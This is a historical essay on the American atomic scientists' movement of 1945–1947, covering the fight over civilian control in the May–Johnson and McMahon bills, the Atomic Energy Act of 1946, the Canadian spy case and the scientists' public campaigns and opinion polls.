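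The people who ran the movement were young. Of 23 delegates at the Washington office in November, only six were 35 or older. Higinbotham, who was 35, had offered to spend a year managing the office. When Time magazine visited in early 1946, the office was in a fifth-floor attic on K Street and he was working 70 hours a week. His colleague John Simpson, a 29-year-old physicist from the Met Lab, was in London trying to organize a world federation of scientists. Time reported that nine out of ten of these lobbyists had never voted. That figure sounds like a guess, but inexperience was part of their appeal. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who joined in 1947 after arriving from England, was amazed that the leader was not "Sir Somebody-Something".

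Most of the work was ordinary lobbying. Higinbotham and the others called on congressmen, talked to reporters, lectured to local organizations and answered the telephone. Leaders of large national organizations came to see them. They were always short of money, and *Time* reported that the young scientists were almost broke. They sent frequent appeals by letter and telegram, and from 1946 an Emergency Committee chaired by Einstein raised funds for them.

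In its own history, the Federation of American Scientists describes its Washington office as coordinating local associations that had sprung up spontaneously. The office did not command these associations, which had their own members and issued their own statements. They kept one another informed by post, and newsletters, press releases and statements from sister groups make up most of the American Institute of Physics' *Association of Cambridge Scientists records, 1945-1946*. By September 1946 the Federation also had a council, which reported back to the associations. Higinbotham saw his job as finding positions that everyone could accept, an approach that suited a loose federation but favored short statements of principle over detailed plans.

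Secrecy rules still limited what members could say. In practice, they could discuss what was in the Smyth Report, which the government had released in August. Groves warned in its foreword that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. The limits on new research were much less clear. The chemist Joseph Kennedy told *Time* that the Army had forbidden work "connected with the bomb", but the Army had not told anyone which subjects were connected. The rules hurt the scientists' political case less than their research, because they could make that case without revealing secrets.

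### No secret, no defense, international control

The Los Alamos association reduced its case to three points: there was no secret, no defense could prevent great devastation, and so there had to be "world control". Higinbotham writes that these points became the movement's policy.

The first point was that, contrary to popular belief, no single "atomic secret" had made the bomb possible, so the United States had none to keep. Physicists everywhere had known about fission since 1939. The most valuable fact that foreign governments could not have known before August 1945 was that a bomb would work, and after Hiroshima everyone knew it. Franck's committee had anticipated this, writing that if the United States did not reveal the bomb, other countries would enter the race on guesswork, "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work.'" The Smyth Report then described the main methods of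 making fissile material, which reduced other countries' uncertainty about where to start.

The remaining secrets were mostly about engineering: how to build the separation membranes, run a plutonium plant or shape the explosives. The Soviet effort to steal this knowledge showed that it was valuable. But competent engineers with enough money could work it out for themselves, so it gave the United States a head start rather than a permanent monopoly. Higinbotham's claim that scientists anywhere could now figure out how to make atomic weapons makes this sound too easy because it leaves out the need for factories. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) summarizes the more careful view of the Met Lab's scientists, that many nations could make bombs if they had fissile material. This meant that governments should try to control the material and the plants, since they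 could not control the ideas.

The argument over how long the secret would last affected almost everything else the scientists wanted. If other countries needed fifteen years to build a bomb, as Groves estimated, it made sense to guard the secret and put off negotiating. But if the Los Alamos association was right that they needed only "a few years", secrecy would slow American research and use up the time in which the United States had something to bargain with.

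The second point, that there was no defense, rested on simple arithmetic. Higinbotham, who had worked on radar before Los Alamos, reckoned that the best defenses in Europe had shot down about ten percent of attacking bombers. That could be enough against ordinary bombs, because it takes many raids to destroy a city, and an air force that loses a tenth of its planes on every raid has lost more than half of them after seven. But a single plane with an atomic bomb could destroy a city. If ten such planes attacked, the defenders would need about a 93 percent chance of stopping each one to have an even chance of stopping them all. The association concluded that complete interception was impossible, and that a country that feared attack would have to abandon its cities and decentralize its communications.

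Nobody at Los Alamos seems to have disputed these two points, but Teller rejected the third because he considered world control a political conclusion, not a technical one. This was consistent with his decision in July not to circulate Szilard's petition. Szilard's answer, which reached Los Alamos later, was that anyone who raises a fire alarm in a packed theater should also point out the way to safety.

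Szilard had a good reason for offering the public a way out, but Teller was right about the logic. A reader could accept that the monopoly would be short and that defense was hopeless, and still conclude that the United States should build as many bombs as possible to deter an attack. Higinbotham had come partway toward this view. After watching the first test in July, he lay awake thinking that the Soviet Union might destroy America, but over the next few days he decided that even Stalin would gain nothing by wrecking cities he could not occupy. He thought America's allies in Europe were in more danger. He wrote this account decades later and may have remembered his reasoning as neater than it was, but it shows that a person could believe the country was vulnerable to attack without expecting one.

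The association's one technical claim for international control was that it was scientifically feasible and need not interfere with "free and profitable peacetime research and development". Feasibility was plausible, since the plants were huge and the ore was traceable. It was doubtful that control would leave peacetime research free, because peaceful and military work overlapped so much that any system strict enough to be reassuring would have to restrict both. The scientists had not yet designed such a system, and the following year Lilienthal's consultants had to consider how much freedom it would leave.

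### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

In December 1945 Eugene Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago* as a newsletter for the Chicago group. University at Albany's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1945-1973* quotes its founding purpose, which was to call attention to the dangers of atomic energy and "the urgent need for its control by a civilian agency". The wording reflects that winter's fight in Congress, which had temporarily made international control a lower priority.

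The editors dropped "of Chicago" from the title in 1946, and the newsletter grew into a forum for scientists interested in public policy. Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report for a handful of officials, could now make the same arguments to the public.

### Advisers and rank and file

Most members of the movement were young laboratory scientists. It had some eminent supporters, such as Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had worked on isotope separation at Columbia, but the scientists with the most influence in government mostly stayed out of it. Drueding lists Lawrence, Oppenheimer, Conant, Compton and Fermi as conspicuously absent.

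The two groups disagreed less about international control than about how to get it. In the Nuclear Museum's *Alice Kimball Smith's Interview*, recorded in 1982, Smith pointed out that Bush and Conant had brought international control into official thinking and that Stimson took the idea from them. These men had spent the war working alongside officials and generals, and they expected to keep persuading them in private. The younger scientists knew the Army mainly as the enforcer of security rules, which had also kept them apart from their senior colleagues. Simpson recalled that when he and his friends began to discuss the bomb's future at the Met Lab, they did not know that Franck and Szilard were already doing the same.

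The division came into the open on October 11, when Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram backing the May–Johnson bill. The physicist Herbert Anderson wrote to Higinbotham that his confidence in these leaders was shaken, and guessed that someone had "duped" them into supporting a bill they had never seen. Chicago and Oak Ridge were the angriest. Los Alamos was more willing to believe Oppenheimer when he said that he was working to improve the bill and that public opposition would do harm. Drueding attributes the difference to Oppenheimer's having let his scientists talk freely among themselves during the war, while the other sites were compartmentalized. Recent experience probably mattered too, since the Met Lab's scientists had gone through official channels in June and July and got nowhere, while nobody at Los Alamos had signed the petition.

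Compton did not sign the telegram, but he disliked the lobbying. He complained to his brother that some of "our scientific boys" had confused the issue by taking their views to congressmen. He wanted scientists who spoke about politics to make clear that they were speaking as citizens. The Los Alamos association had started from the opposite idea. Its founding motion stated that scientists' special knowledge gave them "special social responsibilities beyond their obligations as individual citizens".

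Each side had a point. Smith worried that the public would lose respect for science if scientists presented opposite political conclusions as facts, and the quarrel over the bill showed how quickly that could happen. But Drueding notes that Compton and the other advisers saw no contradiction in giving political advice when officials asked for it. In effect, Compton's rule left policy to the scientists the government had already chosen to consult.

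His idea of control was also very different from the Franck Report's. In a 1946 essay that Byers quotes, he proposed a world police with an air force "equipped with atomic bombs", and urged the United States to establish it quickly while its monopoly lasted. So people who spoke of international control could want quite different things.

Oppenheimer's role is the hardest to define. He joined the Los Alamos association when he resigned as the laboratory's director, and Smith remembered him as a discreet adviser to the young men who ran the Washington office. On November 2 he spoke to the association as "a fellow worrier about the fix we are in". The laboratory later republished the speech as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. Smith took her book's title from the speech, and understood him to be repeating Bohr's hope that so great a peril might force nations to learn to live together. Drueding thinks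 that Smith overstates his support for the movement, since he also telephoned and telegraphed Los Alamos to quiet the protests and rebuked the scientists before Congress for distrusting the military. The two accounts are compatible, because he shared the movement's aim and helped it in private but did not want it to embarrass the officials he was advising.

### World control or world government?

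Members also disagreed about what "world control" meant. To some it meant a treaty and an agency with inspectors. Others thought that no agency could discipline a great power, and that only a world government with authority over nations would be enough. Einstein, the movement's most famous supporter, argued for a world government in the *Atlantic Monthly* in November 1945. He proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found it, and that the United States entrust it with "the secret of the bomb", a phrase the movement's members were trying to get rid of.

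The movement warned that there was no defense against the bomb, which made a treaty that a great power could break look dangerously weak and strengthened the case for world government. But it also warned that other countries would have the bomb within a few years, too soon to persuade governments to give up their sovereignty. The Federation concentrated on atomic energy, where there was at least a negotiation to influence. Local groups kept arguing about world government, and in 1947 the Oak Ridge association produced a paper called *The UN and World Government*.

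## How did they fight for civilian control at home, and what did it cost them?

The movement spent most of its first year fighting over an American law. Its members cared more about international control, but in October 1945 the War Department asked Congress to decide quickly who would run atomic energy at home. The scientists feared that a bad law would ruin the chances of international negotiation before it began. They got the civilian commission they wanted, but the final law set a harsher maximum penalty for leaking secrets than the bill they had set out to defeat.

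### The May–Johnson bill

The bill grew out of a 1944 proposal by Bush and Conant. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted it the following summer and modelled the new agency on the Manhattan Project. When the draft circulated among the departments, the State Department objected because it was still trying to work out an international agreement. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on October 3, 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

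The May-Johnson bill would have created a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the program from day to day. According to Drueding, the commission would have had custody of all ores, plants, stocks, patents and technical information. It would also have had full power over research on any scale that involved fission or turned one element into another, which could include small experiments in a university laboratory. Anyone who broke its security rules would have risked ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. The maximum for passing on information in order to endanger the United States would have been thirty years and $300,000.

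The Met Lab's scientists worried about who would hold these powers. The bill allowed, but did not require, officers to serve as administrator and deputy. Herbert Anderson wrote to Higinbotham that people in Chicago expected an Army man as administrator and a Navy man as deputy. The part-time commissioners would then leave most decisions to these two officers. Drueding does not think the bill was an overt grab for military control, and the slogan of "civilian control" made the dispute sound simpler than it was.

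The scientists had a better argument about accountability. The Chicago and Oak Ridge associations complained in a petition, quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because it could use its own security rules to hide whatever a critic might want to examine. The same would have been true of an all-civilian commission.

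They also objected to the bill because it made no provision for a future international agreement and contained little about peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at Oak Ridge, thought a foreign scientist who read it would conclude that the Americans were "getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

Senior scientists had several reasons to back the bill. Bush and Conant were defending a version of their own plan. According to Gosling, they testified with Groves that only a government body with sweeping powers could prevent misuse. Oppenheimer wanted a law in place so that physicists could get back to work and diplomats would have something to build on. He told a congressional committee that "you could do almost anything under that bill", and that a wise commission could work with almost complete freedom, though he did not know whether it would. He was willing to rely on the government to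 appoint wise people, while the younger scientists wanted the law to protect them if it did not. According to a rumor of the time, which has never been confirmed, Groves had described the bill aloud to Oppenheimer's panel without mentioning the possibility of military control.

### The demand for hearings

May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, opened its hearing on the bill on October 9 and closed it after one day. He called Secretary of War Robert Patterson, Groves, Bush and Conant, all of whom supported the bill. At about the same time Szilard brought copies of the bill back to Chicago, and the scientists there met that evening to discuss it.

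Szilard, Urey and the physicist Edward Condon called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". They and others went to Washington and put their case to a group of congressmen. According to TIME's *The Atomic Age*, some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. Helen Gahagan Douglas, a California Democrat, supported the scientists and argued that the public needed to know more before its representatives acted. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large federation of trade unions, also took their side.

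May gave way and held a second day of hearings on October 18. Szilard and Anderson testified that the bill was too strict and would drive young scientists out of the field. Compton criticized its security provisions and regretted that it offered so little on the benefits of atomic energy. Oppenheimer still wanted the bill passed, with an amendment to keep the commission from holding up research.

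Protests continued after the hearing. On October 23, sixty scientists, educators and civic leaders sent a telegram opposing the administrator's broad powers. But about two hundred people from universities and research institutions around Los Angeles, including Oppenheimer, signed an open letter supporting the bill. They called themselves "private citizens", as Compton thought scientists should when they spoke about politics. The House committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the penalties, but these changes did not satisfy the opponents.

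The scientists had help in defeating the bill. Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, held it up in the Senate, and John Snyder, who directed the administration's conversion of industry to peacetime, gave Truman a list of its faults. Truman began to withdraw his support in November, and by December opposition in the Senate was so strong that the bill never came up for discussion. The scientists contributed mainly by delaying the bill. May had tried to close the hearings after a single day of supporters' testimony, and the extra weeks gave members of Congress and people with access to the president time to find their own objections.

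### McMahon's bill

Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman. He chose Condon as its scientific adviser. The committee was not friendly, however. Vandenberg and Johnson, the co-sponsor of the rival bill, both attended its hearing on November 28 (U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). Most of the early witnesses were scientists, and the movement gave the senators lessons in basic nuclear physics.

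McMahon introduced his bill on December 20. A commission of full-time civilians, answerable to the president, would be the only producer of fissile material and license others to use atomic devices. It would publish quarterly reports and be required to spread scientific information as well as control it. Penalties would not exceed those in the Espionage Act. Any later international agreement would override the bill. Drueding writes that it met all of the scientists' objections to the May–Johnson bill.

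Groves opposed the bill. He thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the military, not civilians, to hold the finished weapons. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full-time, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal made a narrower criticism when hearings began in January. He pointed out that the bill gave the commission no formal link to the armed forces, which would have to plan for wars fought with weapons they did not control. Harrison Davies, a biochemist testifying for the Federation, replied that communication with the military was vital but that giving it any share in control would break with American tradition.

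Truman (1946) sided with McMahon on most points. His *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* asked for a commission made up "exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve. He wanted genuine freedom for independent research, and a commission ready to carry out international agreements on inspection at once. Even Patterson testified for civilian control on February 14, though without much enthusiasm.

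### The spy ring in Canada

Two days later, news broke that the Canadian police had arrested 22 people in connection with a Soviet spy ring. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected five months earlier, on September 5, 1945, with more than a hundred documents. They led investigators to Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the atomic project in Canada. Prime Minister Mackenzie King had kept the matter quiet, partly because he feared that a scandal would damage the coming talks on atomic control.

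He lost that choice when someone leaked the story to the American columnist and broadcaster Drew Pearson. Historians have usually blamed J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, who stood to gain from a spy scare. Molinaro (2017), in *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help*, argues from declassified British files that Britain was probably behind the leak. British officials wanted arrests and publicity, with attention on Soviet interest in American secrets rather than on the British physicist who had spied. In an October 1945 memorandum, MI5, Britain's security service, had considered "an inspired but unofficial leakage to the press". In December the British High Commissioner in Ottawa wrote that a press leak might be the only way to get King to act.

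These documents show that British officials had a motive and had thought of the method, but not that anyone carried it out. One document is evidence against British involvement. In January 1946 an officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told London that a colleague had met Pearson and gathered that Hoover was the source. If MI6 had planted the story, it would have had little reason to report this to its headquarters, unless the officer was hiding something from them. Molinaro concedes that the individual who leaked the story remains unknown.

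The Army quickly turned the scandal against the scientists. On February 18 the Pittsburgh Press, in a story reprinted in *Canada espionage case (2-15-46)*, reported Groves's claim that the country had lost more security on the bomb in the past four weeks than during its entire wartime development. He declined to name the source of the leaks. Other Army sources blamed loose talk by people who had worked on the bomb and testimony before McMahon's committee. The committee's hearings on the bill had begun almost exactly four weeks earlier. Committee sources answered that no witness had disclosed confidential atomic information in public.

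Nothing in the Canadian case supported the Army's accusation. The people Gouzenko named had passed their information during the war, under the secrecy rules the Army wanted to keep. But the arrests came a week after an aggressive speech by Stalin and shortly before Soviet troops missed the deadline for leaving Iran, and few people still wrote to Congress in support of McMahon's bill.

The scare also showed that the scientists had done little to convince the senators of their first point, that there was no atomic secret to keep. According to TIME's *The Congress*, the senators all agreed that the United States should keep the secret, and argued only over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The scientists had been winning the argument for civilian control, but once spies were in the news, guarding the secret seemed to many people like a soldier's job.

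### The Vandenberg amendment

On March 12 Vandenberg proposed a military board to sit alongside the commission. The commission would have to consult the board on every atomic matter the board considered relevant to defense, and the board would have full opportunity to examine every matter before the commission. This would have let the board set the limits of its own authority. Peaceful and military uses overlapped so much that almost any question about reactors or fissile material could count as relevant to defense.

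A week later Thorfin Hogness, a chemist from the University of Chicago, went to Washington and met General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's Chief of Staff, who favored limiting the military's power over atomic energy. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment. The new version confined the board to military applications, made it answer to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and gave it a right to be kept "fully informed" instead of the right to look into everything. The committee accepted it on April 2, with McMahon abstaining.

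Some of the scientists thought Hogness could have got more if he had asked. None of the associations formally approved the compromise, but none campaigned against it. The compromise gave the armed forces roughly the link Forrestal had asked for in January and left decisions with the civilians.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The more damaging changes were to the rules on secrecy. In April, legislators changed the title of the bill's section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". McMahon's original bill had left atomic information open unless the commission restricted it, but the revised bill made it secret unless the commission released it. Despite their objections, the Federation's leaders decided to push for its passage.

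The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on June 1. It then went to May's committee in the House, where members added amendments behind closed doors, including one that reserved two seats on the commission for military men. J. Parnell Thomas, a Republican congressman, tried to stall the bill by drawing attention to an investigation of alleged subversion at Oak Ridge. The House passed it on July 20 by 265 votes to 79, with 71 amendments. The scientists telephoned, visited and telegraphed members of the joint committee reconciling the two versions. The joint committee removed the military seats but kept severe penalties and gave the FBI wide powers. Both houses approved the result on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1.

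| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the program | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Military role | Officers may be administrator and deputy | No formal role | Liaison committee on military applications |
| Information | Commission may keep secret whatever it chooses | Open unless restricted | Secret unless released |
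| Maximum penalty for leaks | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |
| International agreements | Not mentioned | Override the law | Override the law |

The Act defined all information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons as "restricted data", no matter who had worked it out or how. A physicist who derived such a result alone, without seeing a government document, could not freely publish it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", and the rule is still in force.

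The law also barred Britain and Canada, America's wartime allies, from receiving restricted data. Roosevelt and Churchill had promised each other full collaboration after the war, but the Senate had never seen their agreements. The scientists had argued that secrecy would push other countries into separate weapons programs. The law they had helped to pass contributed to such a program in Britain, which had been America's closest partner and went on to build its own bomb.

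The Act did establish civilian control, but part of it did not last. The Act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. Under Truman, the commission kept almost the whole stockpile, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but from the Eisenhower administration onward the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington that July to lobby for the Association of Cambridge Scientists, told The Harvard Crimson in *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill* that the bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

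### Did the fight crowd out international control?

The historian Barton Bernstein has argued that the domestic fight took effort the scientists needed for international control. The timing supports this. In November 1945, members of the movement in Washington were studying whether inspectors could detect weapons work at each stage of production. In January a War Department committee took over these studies, while the State Department began work on its own plan. Drueding writes that the scientists were grateful, because the domestic bill took so much of their attention. In mid-March, the same week that Hogness went to Washington about the Vandenberg amendment, Truman chose Baruch to present the American plan. When Baruch addressed the United Nations on June 14, the scientists were trying to rescue the McMahon bill from May's committee.

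It is harder to show that the lost effort would have made a difference. Philip Morrison and Robert Bacher of Los Alamos, who both favored international control, sat on the War Department's committee, and Oppenheimer was working on the State Department's plan, so the scientists' ideas were well represented without any lobbying. The Chicago association also still did some work on the subject, advising a group of university experts who published a draft treaty that April. A few dozen scientists could change the outcome only in Congress, but after June the decisions on international control lay with diplomats and foreign governments, whom telegrams from Oak Ridge were unlikely to sway.

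The scientists also could not have safely ignored the May–Johnson bill. It might have passed within weeks, and it would have created a U.S. atomic agency without providing for an international agreement, just as the government was proposing one.

The fight did give the movement some standing. In 1948 a legal scholar quoted by the National WWII Museum wrote that these "political unknowns" had become a major factor in atomic legislation. Before October 1945 the scientists could not get a memorandum to the Secretary of War, and by the following spring one of them was rewriting an amendment with a leading Republican senator. But their standing was limited. Even after they had spent months in Washington, officials often told them that they were not competent to discuss policy because they were scientists, not senators. Congress listened to them on how to organize an atomic agency, but the law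 it passed contradicted their view that there was no secret worth guarding, an issue that mattered far more to any deal with the Soviet Union.

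## How did they campaign for public support, and did opinion move?

While some of the scientists lobbied Congress, others tried to win over the public. They believed that Americans who understood the bomb would demand international control, and politicians would then have to follow. Most Americans came to accept that other countries would soon have the bomb, and many had thought so from the start. But over the next two years, the public became more willing to build bombs and less hopeful of an agreement.

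### Books, films and frightening speeches

The Federation worked closely with the National Committee on Atomic Information, an alliance of labor, religious, educational and other national organizations that distributed material on atomic energy to their members. In March 1946 the Federation's scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays by Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and others. It sold 100,000 copies and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list.

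In October the National Committee released a nine-minute film with the same title. The filmmakers compared the killing power of weapons through history, from a Roman soldier's lance, which killed one person, to the Hiroshima bomb, which killed more than 100,000. They then imagined the same destruction in New York, Chicago and San Francisco, and ended by urging nations to unite under the United Nations. Raymond Gram Swing, a well-known radio commentator who was already devoting his Friday broadcasts to atomic energy, narrated the film.

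Much of the campaign was deliberately frightening, and *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) collects examples. Harold Urey opened an article in *Collier's* in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." Higinbotham warned readers of the *New York Times Magazine* that if war came, they or their homes might disappear in the next second. Activist groups helped script radio dramas, including one on a Chicago station that ended with troops closing the ruined city for good. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background".

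### The Emergency Committee

Einstein and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946 to pay for this work. Einstein was chairman and Urey vice-chairman, and the other trustees included Szilard, Hogness and the chemist Linus Pauling. Einstein first appealed for $200,000 that May, and by December he was asking for $1 million. The committee passed the money on to other groups, including the National Committee, the Federation and the *Bulletin*, and several of its members gave lecture tours.

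Einstein thought the public, rather than diplomats, would ultimately decide what to do about atomic energy. "To the village square we must carry the facts of atomic energy," he wrote in June, in an article quoted in Melillo's *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*. The committee listed six facts that it said all scientists accepted. Some were technical: atomic bombs were now cheap to make in large numbers, they would become more destructive, and, as the movement had argued from the start, there was no lasting secret and no defense. Others were political judgments that not all scientists accepted: that preparing for atomic war would ruin the social order, and that international control and eventually the elimination of war were the only solution. The previous year, Teller had objected to presenting world control as a technical conclusion.

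### The Advertising Council campaign

The scientists made their most ambitious attempt to reach a mass audience through the advertising industry. On February 14, 1946, Higinbotham wrote to the industry's public-service organization, the War Advertising Council (soon renamed the Advertising Council), asking it to present the basic facts that made some form of world control necessary. Oppenheimer met its officials a few weeks later to support the request.

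The scientists' associations at Los Alamos and Chicago had already formed when Oppenheimer met Truman on October 25, 1945, and Chicago's had made public education one of its main purposes. Melillo traces the decision to appeal to the public to that meeting, where Oppenheimer told the president he had blood on his hands and made a very bad impression. The meeting may have added to the scientists' frustration, but it did not start the public campaign.

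In late summer 1946, announcers and hosts began reading the advertisements on popular radio programs, including *Quiz Kids*, *Amos 'n' Andy* and Bob Hope's show. This was a sensible way to reach people who avoided serious broadcasts, because about 85 percent of Americans had a working radio that summer but fewer than four in ten listened to programs on world affairs.

The advertisements asked little of listeners. One, broadcast on NBC on September 13, told them to read the newspapers, form discussion groups and remember that their vote might someday help decide whether atomic energy served war or peace. Another, in November, compared ignorance to a keg of dynamite that listeners were sitting on. Neither named a plan to support or a person to write to.

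Melillo gives several reasons for this. The scientists assumed that people who had the facts would draw the right conclusion. But they disagreed about what that conclusion was. Some wanted a stronger United Nations, while others wanted a world government to which nations would surrender their armed forces. And they could not raise enough money for print advertising or for a pamphlet to accompany the radio messages, so listeners heard the warning without a fuller explanation of the remedy.

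Even with more money, the scientists would have found it hard to write a good request to listeners. During the fight over the May–Johnson bill, they could ask people to write to Congress about a particular vote. There was no such vote on international control, and by the time the advertisements aired, the American government had put its own plan before the United Nations. A listener who wrote to Washington in favor of international control would have been supporting official policy. To ask for more, the scientists would have had to explain what was wrong with the American plan in a few seconds between jokes. Melillo calls the campaign their best hope of getting Truman to negotiate further, but it began only about four months before the UNAEC voted.

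### What the polls asked

In September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, while about 90 percent thought the United States could not keep it for long. Further polls followed that autumn. *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946) collected results from Gallup, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) and *Fortune*, all based on national cross-sections. Interviewers at the time generally chose whom to question within set quotas, so differences of a few points mean little. The dates below are when the pollsters released the results.

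| Release date, 1945 | Pollster | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | Gallup | What is the most important problem facing the country in the next year? | Jobs 42%; strikes and labor troubles 32%; controlling the atomic bomb 2% |
| October 27 | Gallup | Should the secret of making atomic bombs be under the control of the UN Security Council, or should the United States keep it? | Security Council 17%; United States 71% |
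| October 27 | Gallup | Can the United States keep the secret, or will other nations develop bombs? | Keep it 22%; others will develop bombs 65% |
| November 24 | NORC | Should the country rely more on making better bombs than anyone else, or on the world organization preventing their use? | Better bombs 43%; world organization 48% |
| November 30 | *Fortune* | How soon will another country develop a bomb without American help? | Within about five years 66%; later 12%; never 4.5% |
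| December 1 | NORC | Which would work better: a world police force with atomic bombs, or a kind of world government that bans them and sends detectives to enforce the ban? | Police force 31%; world government 54% |
| December 8 | NORC | How much danger is there of an atomic attack on the United States in the next 25 years? | Very real 59%; slight 24%; none 10% |

The 17 percent figure came from a Gallup question about who should have "the secret". That wording made the choice sound like giving something valuable away, so the figure did not measure support for international control in general. Melillo cites the result as one of the scientists' reasons for wanting an advertising campaign, but leaves the word "secret" out of the question. When pollsters described an agreement instead, they got very different answers. Also in October, 67 percent said that the major powers and other countries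 should agree never to use atomic bombs as a weapon of war. This was easy to support because it required no inspectors and no surrender of plants. But the NORC question released on December 1 described a world government that could forbid even the United States to make bombs, and 54 percent thought this had the better chance of working, though that does not necessarily mean they wanted it.

The scientists had hoped that people would turn to international control once they stopped believing the atomic secret could be kept permanently. Most of the public had stopped believing this by October 1945 but still did not want to share what the country had. This was not irrational, since someone who expected the monopoly to end in five years could still want to keep it for those five years.

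*The Politics of Failure*, a dissertation by Graham (1989), is the fullest study of how these attitudes changed and draws on 131 questions from 35 national and four state surveys. At first, more than 70 percent supported the basic idea of international control, and inspection was at least as popular. In March 1946 a majority favored control even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy those it had. Support for negotiating weakened after that but never disappeared.

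Support for American restraint fell faster. In June 1946, 52 percent opposed the United States handing its bombs to an international organization on its own initiative, and by November 68 percent did. Graham also writes that opposition to building bombs fell from 48 percent in October 1945 to about a quarter a year later. But the first figure seems to come from the NORC question about relying on the world organization, which was not about whether to stop making bombs. Gallup's figures are a better guide. In May 1946, 61 percent wanted to keep manufacturing bombs, and in a later poll reported by Time, 70 percent did. Yet over roughly the same period, the share who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69 to 55 percent.

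Views of the Soviet Union worsened too. Graham finds that an average of about 37 percent of Americans expected it to cooperate with the United States between October 1945 and December 1946, but only about 22 percent did from early 1947 until the first Soviet atomic test. By October 1947, fewer than 15 percent thought the atomic talks had a good chance of success. These changes came during a spy scandal and a series of quarrels with Moscow, so the polls cannot show how much the scientists' campaign affected opinion, but other events outweighed any support it may have won.

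### Before and after Bikini

In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands. A committee of the Social Science Research Council saw the tests as a chance to study public reactions. Researchers surveyed the country in June and again in August, using both ordinary polls and longer interviews. The Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation funded the work through Cornell University. The full report, *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947), became the basis of Cottrell and Eberhart's book *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (1948).

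The Bikini tests changed public opinion very little. Eberhart (1947), writing about the interviews in the *Bulletin*, reported that many people were surprised the bombs had not destroyed more ships but still regarded the bomb as a weapon in a class of its own. Graham likewise finds at most small changes in opinion after the tests, despite the enormous publicity.

The interviews are more useful as evidence about the campaign's first year. By August 1946, 98 percent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb. Only 2 percent thought that other countries would never make one, and another 5 percent thought it would take them ten years or "a long time". But only a quarter agreed with the scientists that there was no defense. Well over a third expected the United States to work out a defense before anyone else had the bomb, and this view was common even among relatively well-informed people. Those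 who held it reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a way to stop it.

A third of the people interviewed could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. Those who could overwhelmingly opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took this to mean giving the secret to foreign countries. Many contradicted themselves, saying that other countries would soon have the bomb and then arguing that it kept the peace because only the United States had it.

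Half of those interviewed were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted they were worried. Only one in seven of the unworried argued that the bomb posed no threat to the country. The rest tended to say that they could do nothing about it or had other things to think about. One said, "I let the government worry about it," and another, who was picking apples for a dollar a bushel, saw no reason to worry.

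The interviews also suggest that some of the campaign's methods could do little. Less than 1 percent of people had got most of their information about the bomb from books, so *One World or None* probably reached readers who were already interested. Graham finds that people who followed public affairs favored international control more than the general public did, but sees no sign that their views spread. The researchers finished too early to judge the film, which came out in October, or most of the radio advertising.

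### Did fear backfire?

From the beginning, some of the scientists' allies disliked the emphasis on fear. Bohr wanted to stress what countries could gain by cooperating. In 1946 the critic Lewis Mumford warned that the louder the scientists shouted, the less people would hear them. Lilienthal complained in 1947 that the public had been living on horror stories and that fear was "an unreliable ally", though he had a stake in promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy.

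In January 1950, after the first Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. Boyer later criticized the campaign, arguing that people the scientists had taught to fear atomic war looked for safety in bigger weapons. Rabinowitch had reached a similar conclusion by January 1951. He wrote that the scientists had left Americans "half-educated", aware of the bomb's power but not convinced that negotiation was the best way to escape it, and had driven many into "abject fear or blind hatred".

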